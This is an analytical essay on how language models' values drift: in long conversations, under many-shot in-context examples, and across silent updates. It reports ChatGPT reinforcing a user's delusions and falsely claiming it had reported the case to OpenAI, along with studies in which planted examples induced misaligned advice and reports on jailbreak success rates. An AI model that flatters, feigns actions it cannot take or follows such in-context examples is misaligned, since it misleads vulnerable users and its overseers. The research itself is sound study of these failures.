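A conversation can also settle into an undesirable pattern. Ko and Geiping use the term "attractor" for the region where a model's conversations tend to end up, whatever their topic. They cite a 2025 report from Anthropic that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. This could happen if each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had just shown.

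When Ko and Geiping paired two different models, the models' final answers were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Models that talked to Claude Haiku began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku often does.

The style a model settles into is a poor guide to where its opinions will go. When models were not assigned a side, they settled at different levels of support for the statements under debate and did not become steadily more extreme. When they had assigned sides and different partners, some became more neutral, while Grok kept a strong position. GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes ended up more supportive of it.

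Most of these conversations had no human in them. A person might stop two speakers from amplifying each other by objecting, getting bored or changing the subject, but could also become more and more convinced and return the next day.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

For weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. It told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die. It also urged him to contact government agencies. With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed more than a million words of transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

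When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it had, and a few hours later said the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger such a review or see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation.

This was harmful conduct, not just a change of tone. While Brooks believed in his discoveries, ChatGPT told him they were real, and when he turned against them, it assured him that his complaint was being handled properly. But both times it told him something false that he would probably have liked to be true, so a defender of the fixed-weights view could say that its disposition stayed the same and only his messages changed.

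The false promises may not have depended on a long conversation. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. A model without accurate information about what its software can do might make the same claim in its first reply. ChatGPT's confirmation of the user's delusions better matches the weakening safeguards that OpenAI later described, but a single transcript doesn't show how the same model would have responded to the user's claims in a fresh chat.

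### Did the model know better?

ChatGPT might have come to treat Brooks's discoveries as real. Or it might have been able to recognise them as false while it put agreement ahead of honesty. It might also have slipped into a science-fiction story in which such discoveries are normal. These explanations predict different results if researchers save the context from a late turn and ask about the same discovery in several ways:

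- in a fresh chat, where the discovery belongs to a stranger;
- in the long conversation, in the user's own words;
- in the long conversation, but with a request for a frank assessment that an independent expert will check.

Suppose the model endorses the discovery in 5% of runs in the fresh chat. In the long conversation, it endorses the discovery in 70% of runs when the user asks in his own words, and in 10% when asked for a frank assessment. The model could then still apply its knowledge in the long conversation, but usually didn't when answering the user. If it endorsed the discovery in 70% of the frank assessments too, the context would have affected more than its manner towards him. The context might have changed what the model treats as true, or drawn it into a story that the request for a frank assessment didn't interrupt.

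A model that gives the right assessment to an expert and the wrong one to a vulnerable user has failed to act on a value, even if its knowledge hasn't changed. Most of what a chatbot does is tell people things, so its honesty depends largely on what it says. Similarly, a doctor who knows a patient is ill but tells him he is well, because that is what the patient wants to hear, has done more than choose the wrong tone.

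Researchers would need many different conversations for this test, since many runs of one would show only how the model treats that user.

Further variations could help decide between the four views. The fixed-weights view would gain support if a short message had the same effect as the long history. For example, a user might say in a new chat that he has already left his job to work on the discovery. If the model agreed with him as often as it did after the long history, it would have had the tendency from the start, and a better test before release could have found it.

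The character view predicts that other traits change too. In the same conversation, the model might become less honest about unrelated matters or more willing to help with a crime, and it might stay that way when the user changes the subject. If the model flatters the user about his discovery but answers everything else as before, a change of character is a poor explanation.

The other two views need evidence from outside the conversation. The whole-system view would gain support if notes saved from the conversation led the model to endorse the discovery from its first answer in a new chat. The usage view would gain support if endorsed delusions became more common only because more people had such conversations.

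## How far do examples in the context override training?

After a chatbot has flattered someone fifty times, its context is long and contains fifty examples of flattery. In studies of long conversations, researchers can rarely tell whether the length or the examples affect the next answer. They can separate the two effects by writing the examples themselves and varying how many they include.

Language models can learn from examples in the context without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, a model can read sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped, and then apply the swapped labels to new sentences. The same ability can work against safety training. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that trained refusals weaken predictably as contrary examples accumulate in the context. The theorem that a context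 acts like a change of weights can't predict how many examples weakening refusals takes.

### Examples as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect with Bayes' rule. It treats each example as evidence about which persona or rule applies. Training sets the prior odds, which are how probable a bad persona is relative to the usual one before the model has read any examples.

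Suppose the prior odds of the bad character to the usual one are 1 to 1,000, and each example is twice as likely to come from the bad character. Each example doubles the odds, and ten doublings multiply them by 1,024, so the two characters become equally probable after about 10 examples.

In practice, evidence adds up more slowly than in proportion to the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues therefore write

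ln o(N) = b + γ · N^(1−α).

Here o(N) is the odds after N examples, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and γ is the weight of the first example. α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose weight. With α = 0, every example counts fully, as in the calculation above. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so the odds become even after about 99 examples, since the square root of 99 is just under 10.

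| Times the odds have doubled | Examples needed if each counts fully | Examples needed if evidence grows with the square root | Probability of the bad character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| 7 | 7 | 49 | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 51% |
| 13 | 13 | 169 | 89% |
| 15 | 15 | 225 | 97% |

Each doubling of the odds takes the same amount of evidence but changes the probability by a different amount. The first doubling raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, which few tests would detect. Doubling the odds from 1:2 to 1:1 raises it from 33% to 50%. As examples accumulate, the probability therefore stays low for a long time and then rises quickly. A tester who stopped at 25 examples in the square-root case would see a rate of 3% and might conclude that the examples hardly mattered.

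The odds are even when ln o(N) is zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set was about one trait, such as psychopathy or the belief that life has no meaning. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 answers that fitted the trait, then measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the trait, much as Lu and colleagues pushed models along the Assistant Axis. The push shifted the log odds by a constant amount, as a different prior would. They then fitted the equation at some strengths of push and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.98.

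That is a very good fit, but for an easy case. The researchers chose traits that they expected a model to pick up almost completely within 128 examples, and all three models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models also only had to judge whether a statement was something they would say, and as with other questionnaires, their answers are weak evidence about what they would do.

### Bad advice on one subject, bad answers on others

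Bigelow and colleagues tested models for the same trait that their examples showed. A change of character should also affect other behaviour, as it did when training on insecure code led models to express a wish to harm people. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples of a narrow kind of bad behaviour in the context can have a similarly broad effect without further training. They called this in-context emergent misalignment and explained it as a conflict between safety and the model's tendency to follow its context.

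In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in newer models. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports in the context, then asked one of 64 questions, mostly about other topics. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice. When the advice appeared as answers for the model to continue, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%.

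One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini told this person to cut off all contact with friends and family at home when its context contained bad answers to continue, but suggested learning a few phrases of the language when the same bad advice appeared as documents. After bad financial advice, the rate of bad answers was still 28.6% on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, so the effect had spread beyond the original subject.

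Bad content alone was therefore not enough. When Liu and colleagues also asked Gemini to continue in the manner of the documents, it gave misaligned answers 54.3% of the time after harmful financial documents and never after harmless ones of the same length. This fits the Bayesian account if an example counts as evidence only when the context presents it as the speaker's own conduct.

A simpler explanation is that the model was following an instruction, stated or implied, to continue the pattern. Liu and colleagues accept that this would produce the same results. They also looked for an internal cause in GPT-OSS-20B and found a direction in its activations that distinguished harmful text it was supposed to continue from the other conditions. But pushing the model along this direction did not make it misbehave, and pushing it the other way worked no better than pushing it along unrelated directions,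 so the experiment gives no causal evidence that the model had switched to a bad character.

Models also differ greatly in how easily the examples affect them. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after examples of financial advice. Kimi K2.5 did so only 1.6% of the time after financial advice, but 6.2% of the time after examples of false beliefs. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, though they collected only 32 answers per condition. A model with a true rate of 5% would give no misaligned answers in 32 tries about 19% of the time. Several older open-weight models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, because they mostly refused or became incoherent.

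Gemini gave misaligned answers less often when the context held more than eight examples of bad financial advice. About 40% of its coherent answers were misaligned after 2, 4 or 8 examples, but the rate fell to 27.4% after 16, 9.4% after 32 and 7.8% after 64, while refusals became more common. Bigelow and colleagues' equation can't produce this fall because it has only two alternatives and every bad example favours the same one. A third alternative could explain it, such as the possibility that someone is trying to manipulate the model, which becomes more plausible after 64 pieces of bad advice in a row. However, the test used a single set of examples, so the later ones may have been less effective.

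### A tipping point after good answers

In 2026, two physicists at George Washington University published a formula in the journal *Patterns* for predicting when a chatbot will switch from helpful to harmful output (Live Science, *Physicists develop early warning system*, October 2026). A February version, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), derived the formula from a simplified attention head.

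They represent good output by a vector B and bad output by a vector D. The head forms a weighted average of the vectors for everything in the conversation so far. The next output is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with that average. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the vectors for the conversation before the model starts, and suppose n good outputs have followed. The lead of good over bad is then proportional to

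Σᵢ wᵢ · (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) − n · w · (B·D − B·B).

The attention weights are wᵢ = exp(Pᵢ·B/T) and w = exp(B·B/T), where T is a constant set by the model's design. The lead reaches zero at

n* = Σᵢ wᵢ · (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) / [w · (B·D − B·B)],

rounded up to a whole number.

For example, suppose that both attention weights are 1, that a single prompt favours good output by 0.5, and that each good output favours bad output by 0.2. Good output's lead starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.3, 0.1 and then −0.1, so the model produces three good outputs and then a bad one. If the prompt itself favours bad output, the first output is bad.

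Good output can favour bad output because a dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. B·D can exceed B·B only if D is longer than B. Unless B·D exceeds B·B, each good output makes the next one more secure, and a delayed switch can't happen. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), which presents an earlier form of the theory, describes attention as spreading more thinly over a growing run of good output before it snaps to the bad output.

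This differs from the Bayesian account of Bigelow and colleagues, in which every good answer is evidence for the good character, so a long run of them makes a bad answer less likely. Under the physicists' formula, a run of good answers can bring the switch to bad answers closer. Under both accounts, bad output tends to lead to more bad output. Researchers could compare the two by filling contexts with different numbers of good answers, using neutral text to keep the length constant, and measuring how often the next answer is bad.

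Johnson and Huo tested their formula on 18 combinations of models and prompts. Excluding two cases that were too close to call, it correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16. Most switches were immediate, so this was a limited test of whether it could predict a delay. On all 18 cases, the formula got 16 right, while a rule that always predicted an immediate switch got 13. The published version was right in 18 of 19 cases across seven models, according to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026).

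The six models in the February version, which include GPT-2, have at most 410 million parameters and were built only to predict text, so they had no trained refusals for the conversation to override. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could move B and D far enough apart to prevent a switch, though they think new subjects or hostile prompts could make one possible again. For larger models, they rely on a study in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts contained harmful content. This support is only indirect, because they couldn't apply their formula to that model without access to its internal vectors. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the theory to many attention layers and finds that extra layers delay the switch in some cases.

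The physicists also asked the same questions, about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm, in two orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The Bayesian account could explain this too, since an early bad answer becomes evidence that affects the later ones.

### When the model supplies its own examples

In most of these experiments, researchers put the examples in the context. The results apply to drift in ordinary use only if a model's own earlier answers can have the same effect. There is good evidence that they can when those answers contain factual mistakes.

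In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so length had its own effect. Larger models were no less susceptible to their own errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by them.

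*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that more than 75% of seven open-weight models' wrong answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions repeated a mistake that the user or the model had already made in the conversation. Some repeats would happen by chance, because each question has only a few wrong options. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even incorrect ones.

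A mistake in the context can worsen a model's answer even when the model recognises it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged that a draft solution to a number puzzle was wrong, but then did much worse on the puzzle than without the draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had with no draft.

Those experiments used mistakes that someone had selected or inserted. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examines real conversations and reports that reasoning errors, invented facts and stylistic quirks can spread from a model's earlier replies to later ones. Replacing all the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries usually preserved answer quality. The same method could test for value drift. If a model's own replies caused the drift, removing them while keeping the user's messages should reverse it.

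The most relevant evidence on values comes from another test by Liu and colleagues, who placed the reckless advice in the conversation as the model's own earlier replies and then asked questions on other subjects. When the user did not ask the model to continue in the same way, Gemini gave misaligned answers to at most 4.8% of the questions, and Grok gave none. When the user did ask, the rates rose to between 46% and 52% for Gemini and between 19% and 35% for Grok. If the same advice had come from a software tool, Grok's rates after the request were only 1% to 2%, so words that appeared to be its own influenced Grok more.

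A history of eight terrible answers had little effect on unrelated questions until the user asked for more of the same. This is evidence against simply inferring drift from planted examples. However, people do make similar requests in ordinary use, such as "keep talking to me like this".

Mathematics also gives a reason to expect a model's own answers to matter less than planted ones. An experimenter can plant only bad examples, but a model also produces good ones, which are evidence for its usual character. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to a flattering character, which flatters in 50% of answers, and 99% to its usual character, which flatters in 25%. It will then flatter 25.25% of the time, and each such answer would raise the flattering character's probability to 1.98%. A frank answer, which it gives the other 74.75% of the time, would lower that probability to 0.67%, so the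 average after one answer, weighted by how often each kind occurs, is still exactly 1%.

If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly, its own answers would never change the average probability of a bad character across conversations, but the probability could still rise sharply in individual ones. If it started at 0.1%, it could reach 50% in at most about 0.2% of conversations, because a larger share would push the average above 0.1%. That is up to 2,000 in a million conversations. Users can make such cases more common, since a user who keeps rewarding flattery adds evidence that the model didn't produce.

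Real models don't follow the rule exactly. In Sinha and colleagues' task, models became less accurate from turn to turn even when nobody had planted errors, whereas the ideal model's average error rate would stay the same. Some of that decline came from the length of the context. It is unclear how much had other causes, or whether flattery and dishonesty build up the way addition errors do.

### Is a strong prior the same as a stable value?

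On the Bayesian account, the weights determine the prior odds of each character and how much each example counts. Both stay fixed during a conversation, while the probability of each character changes. Someone who holds the fixed-weights view can therefore say that the model's values are in the prior, while someone who holds the character view can say that they are in whichever character is currently most probable.

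If training made a bad character a thousand times less probable at the start, it would take only two to four times as many examples to make the odds even. With prior odds of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 20 examples instead of 10, or about 397 instead of 99 in the square-root case. At 100 tokens each, 397 examples would take up about 40,000 tokens, a small part of the context that the largest models accept.

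People don't usually hold their values this way. A woman who cares about honesty may hear a hundred lies from her colleagues and conclude that they are dishonest, but she doesn't take the lies as evidence that she should lie too. In the equation, her γ for lying would be close to zero, whatever her prior. If a model's honesty depends only on a strong prior, it is like an expectation about how the conversation will go, and enough examples can overturn it.

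Testers could distinguish a strong prior from a γ close to zero by adding examples. The rate of bad answers stays low for longer and then rises if the prior is strong, but stays low however many examples the model reads if γ is close to zero. Liu and colleagues' result for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a small test with eight examples, so it can't show which is true of those models. But γ shouldn't be zero for everything, because a useful assistant has to learn a customer's preferred format or a company's writing style from examples.

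Good behaviour in an ordinary test is also weak evidence that a model has a strong prior towards behaving well in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models that researchers had trained on narrow bad behaviour and then tried to protect, for example by mixing in a larger amount of harmless data. The models behaved well on simple questions but misbehaved across a range of subjects when the questions contained cues from the bad training data. One such cue might change a model's behaviour as much as a long series of examples in the context.

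Cues can also reduce the effect of bad examples. Liu and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini to treat the harmful material as untrusted evidence. With the same user messages, the share of misaligned answers fell from 40–56%, depending on the version of the test, to 0 out of 105 in every version. The researchers did not test attacks designed to get around this prompt. The system prompt changed the model's behavior greatly even though the weights and bad examples stayed the same, so a claim that a model's values withstand bad examples should specify the system prompt as well as the model.

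## When a model changes under an unchanged name, what has changed?

The weights of each snapshot of a model stay fixed, but someone who uses the same model name for two years may talk to several snapshots without knowing it. Even with a single snapshot, new instructions, different routing or a server fault can change the answers.

In the notation used earlier, a model's name may refer to one rule p in March and a different one in June. Testers can check whether the rules differ by asking the same questions on both dates. It is harder to say whether the same model has changed its values or a different model has replaced it.

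### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of such a change, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the researchers could ask each the same questions. They set the temperature to 0.1, which removes most of the randomness from the answers.

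| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counts the "happy" numbers in a range correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answers it when the user adds a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Writes code that runs and passes, exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
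| Same code after removal of any extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

(A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1.)

The two models often changed in opposite directions. GPT-4 became more cautious about sensitive questions, while GPT-3.5 became slightly less so. On the prime number questions, GPT-4 stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Less of the code from the June versions ran, simply because they put formatting marks around it.

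The researchers also asked both models 1,506 questions from opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but 22.1% in June, when it would reply that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times, but 27% of its answers changed. When the researchers ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, it gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Chance therefore explains at most about a quarter of the 27%.

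Chen and colleagues mention ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found smaller changes, mostly less than 5% on common benchmarks.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They argued that a model gets its abilities from pre-training, while fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage of training that companies repeat regularly, affects which abilities it displays in response to a given prompt.

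They were writing about the first version of the study, in which every number in the prime test was prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always called them prime and the June GPT-4 nearly always called them composite. They concluded that all the models were guessing and that the update had only changed which answer GPT-4 guessed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4 still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, as in the table. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a prime factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have a prime factor below 30. A model that checked a few small factors and otherwise guessed "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and fail on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The March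 GPT-4 may have had this skill, while the June version didn't use it when asked the same way.

James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

The distinction between ability and behaviour is less reassuring when applied to values. A few clear successes with the right prompt can show that a model has an ability, but a claim about its values concerns what it does when it could also do something else. If an update makes a model flatter its users, a frank answer to a carefully worded prompt doesn't show that the model is still honest.

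However, some changes in behaviour are weak evidence of a change in values. GPT-4's refusal to give opinions in June was a change in whether it answered, and it may have favoured the same answers as before when pressed for one. GPT-3.5's changed answers are better evidence, but some of the questions called for predictions, such as whether the United States would become less important in the world. The June version may also have had a different bias towards the first or last option. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed among the hard problems in evaluation telling whether a result reflects something intrinsic to the model or is an artefact of the prompt.

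### One name in two places

Allan Brooks used ChatGPT through its chat interface, but researchers usually test models through the API, which developers' programs use to send requests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested models through both. Most of the team works at Princeton. They based their audit on Spiral-Bench, a benchmark created by one of the team, Sam Paech.

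The researchers took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, manic plans and messages hidden in everyday noise. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user who could be led into delusions but tried not to start them. Each opening led to four 20-turn conversations, one with ChatGPT-4o and one with ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat interface, for a total of 56. For the chat interface, research assistants copied the messages across by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next.

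Two research assistants and a dated snapshot of GPT-5 graded every reply. They looked for four good behaviours (pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer subject and suggesting outside help) and four bad ones (escalation, reinforcing delusions, flattery and harmful advice). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. Each score below is the average total strength per turn, based on the research assistants' ratings.

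| Behaviour | 4o, API | 4o, chat | 5, API | 5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All good behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

The two assistants agreed only moderately. Their scores correlated at 0.41 for single behaviours and 0.52 for totals of good and bad behaviour. They agreed fairly well about suggestions of outside help (0.68) but hardly at all about harmful advice (0.09), so the audit is weak evidence about harmful advice as a separate category. Each assistant agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other. The main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

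ChatGPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than in the chat interface, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 differed much less between the two, and the gap in its bad behaviour is well within the margin of error. A developer who tested 4o through the API would have badly misjudged what ordinary users saw on the same day.

OpenAI's documentation presents the API names tested here, chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues suggest several reasons why the API and ChatGPT might still behave differently, including system prompts, safety filters, tools and extra training. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, but the researchers saw no indication that the API does this.

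Such routing complicates the study of long conversations. One assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o didn't recognise that something was wrong until around turn 15, and then recommended sleep and a crisis line. One model could have been responding to a worsening conversation, or the software could have switched the conversation to different weights. An outsider who reads only the transcript can't tell which happened. Research on persona drift is more reliable when researchers run the weights themselves, as Lu and colleagues did.

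### A reversal between August and October

The audit also found that the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest had changed over time. When Spiral-Bench tested it in mid-August 2025, shortly after the launch of GPT-5, its score for bad behaviour was about ten times its score for good behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the model offered under the same name in early October, its score for good behaviour was higher by a similar factor.

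The comparison is better controlled than most. Kirgis and colleagues reduced the August data to the same 14 openings and compared grades from GPT-5 in both months. ChatGPT-4o also provided a useful check, because its results through the API were about the same in both months. If the simulated user had become easier to calm, or the grader more generous, 4o's scores would probably have changed too.

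Each test had only 14 conversations per model, and the audit left out a ninth behaviour that the original benchmark graded, claims of consciousness. The October ratio also depends on the grader. The research assistants scored good behaviour 2.6 times as high as bad (5.05 against 1.95), but they didn't grade the August conversations. These limitations could change the size of the reversal but are unlikely to explain all of it.

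A long conversation can also make a small change in the model look large. Kimi K2 played a user who willingly follows the chatbot's lead. If the August version encouraged a strange idea slightly more often at turn 2, the user would bring a stranger idea to turn 3, and the two conversations would diverge from there. A user who goes through all 20 turns would still experience the reversal, but the rule p may have changed less than the totals suggest. To measure the change in p, the researchers could give the October version the August conversations, one turn at a time, and grade only its next reply.

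They don't show what OpenAI changed. The obvious candidate is the GPT-5 update for difficult mental health conversations, released at about the same time. If that update caused the reversal, the reversal was an intended improvement.

A test of an alias is useful if it is dated and repeated. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that attention to benchmarking is "practically for naught" because a company can deploy something different the next day. Their own results for ChatGPT-4o held up for two months, and the August test correctly described what people were using then.

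### Values from one version to the next

The audit measured behavior in one kind of conversation. Other researchers have given successive models broader tests of trustworthiness, morality and politics, and most have found differences. *The Moving Target* tests three generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five trust-related benchmarks, each worded three ways. The average change from one generation to the next was much larger than chance would produce in an unchanged model. Anyone can download these weights, so hidden routing is a less likely explanation than it would be for ChatGPT.

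*"Turning right"?* (2025) reports that newer versions of ChatGPT moved to the right but stayed in the libertarian left. Kaplan also cites Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026), which followed moral values across the released versions of 14 models. By contrast, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) tested six platforms with short stories and found mostly stable moral profiles, with few exceptions.

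In the largest comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten basic values from psychology, such as security, tradition and self-direction. They placed about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey on the same scales. Successive releases in the same model family had different profiles. For example, GPT-4o's three leading values were stimulation, universalism and achievement, while GPT-5's were stimulation, hedonism and universalism.

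Both models were far from the average person, at distances of 0.952 and 0.974, compared with an average distance of 0.527 for people. Two models can be equally far from the average in different directions, so these similar distances don't show that the models have similar values. A tester who tracked only this distance would have missed the change in priorities.

In Zhang and colleagues' figures for recent GPT models, the spread of answers rose from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. This doesn't support their further claim that each generation's answers gather more tightly around a stable core. The tightening they describe may come mainly from the comparison with GPT-2, a 2019 model with no training as an assistant.

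They also found that training a model to follow instructions moved its values in a direction that depended on the developer's method, and that having a model reason before answering moved its scores on all ten values. A provider could therefore shift a model's measured values by changing its default reasoning setting, while keeping the same name and snapshot.

None of these studies directly measures a silent update. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a new name that customers could see. The studies do suggest how far values could move if a provider switched an alias from one release to the next. To learn what happens in smaller updates, researchers have to test dated snapshots of the same model. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) tested several snapshots of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o as separate models, asking each whom a driverless car should spare.

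### Incidents with known causes

Companies have sometimes explained why a model changed, and their accounts point to different parts of the system.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed the weights. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the new version praised users so excessively that many found it unusable. OpenAI withdrew it within a week, and that May attributed the problem to the way it had combined several changes in training. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

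In May 2025, a change to Grok's instructions led it to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X for several hours, even when people had asked about something else. xAI said that someone had altered the system prompt without authorisation, and that the altered prompt directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company restored the prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. One would expect new instructions to cause a sudden change across unrelated conversations, and this episode fits that pattern more clearly than the MechaHitler episode two months later.

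In September 2025, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults in its serving software. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could drop the most probable next token from consideration. These faults changed Claude's answers without changing the model files, though Jason Clinton had seen nowhere for drift to happen the previous year.

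*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* describes a 2026 case in which a fixed Claude snapshot stopped reasoning before answering, although the requested setting stayed the same.

| Case | What changed | Who intended it | Did values change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | OpenAI intended the update but not the flattery | Plausibly, since pleasing users came to outweigh frankness |
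| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Whoever edited it, but not xAI as a company | In the whole system, until xAI restored the prompt |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Serving software | Nobody | Hardly, since the result was mostly mistakes |
| Claude snapshot, 2026 | How often it reasoned first | Unknown | Unclear, since reasoning can alter moral answers |

In all of these cases, users saw a model behave differently under the same name, but the remedies differed. OpenAI had to bring back an older snapshot, xAI had to restore some text, and Anthropic had to repair programs. Someone who saw only the models' answers might have blamed the training in every case.

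The GPT-4o update is the best example here of value drift between versions. It changed what the model treated as a good answer across many subjects, and the company hadn't wanted that change. This is consistent with the fixed-weights view, because the update changed the weights.

### How outsiders can detect a swap

A customer without access to the weights can find out whether the rule behind a model's name has changed by asking the same questions many times in two periods and comparing the distributions of answers.

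Take a question with several possible short answers. Let uᵢ be the probability of answer i in the first period and vᵢ its probability in the second. Two answers drawn from the first period match with probability Σuᵢ², and two from the second match with probability Σvᵢ². One from each period match with probability Σuᵢvᵢ. Now calculate

S = Σuᵢ² + Σvᵢ² − 2 · Σuᵢvᵢ = Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)².

S is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model answered "yes" 60% of the time last month and 40% of the time this month. Two answers from the same month match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and two answers from different months match with probability 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. S is therefore 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08.

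With a limited sample, S will rarely be exactly zero even if nothing has changed. To estimate how large S tends to be by chance, the customer can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate S. If the original S is larger than 990 of 1,000 values calculated this way, that is good evidence of a change. Long answers almost never match exactly, so a test on longer text has to measure partial similarity.

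Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test along these lines in *Model Equality Testing*. They applied it to 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers than the published weights did.

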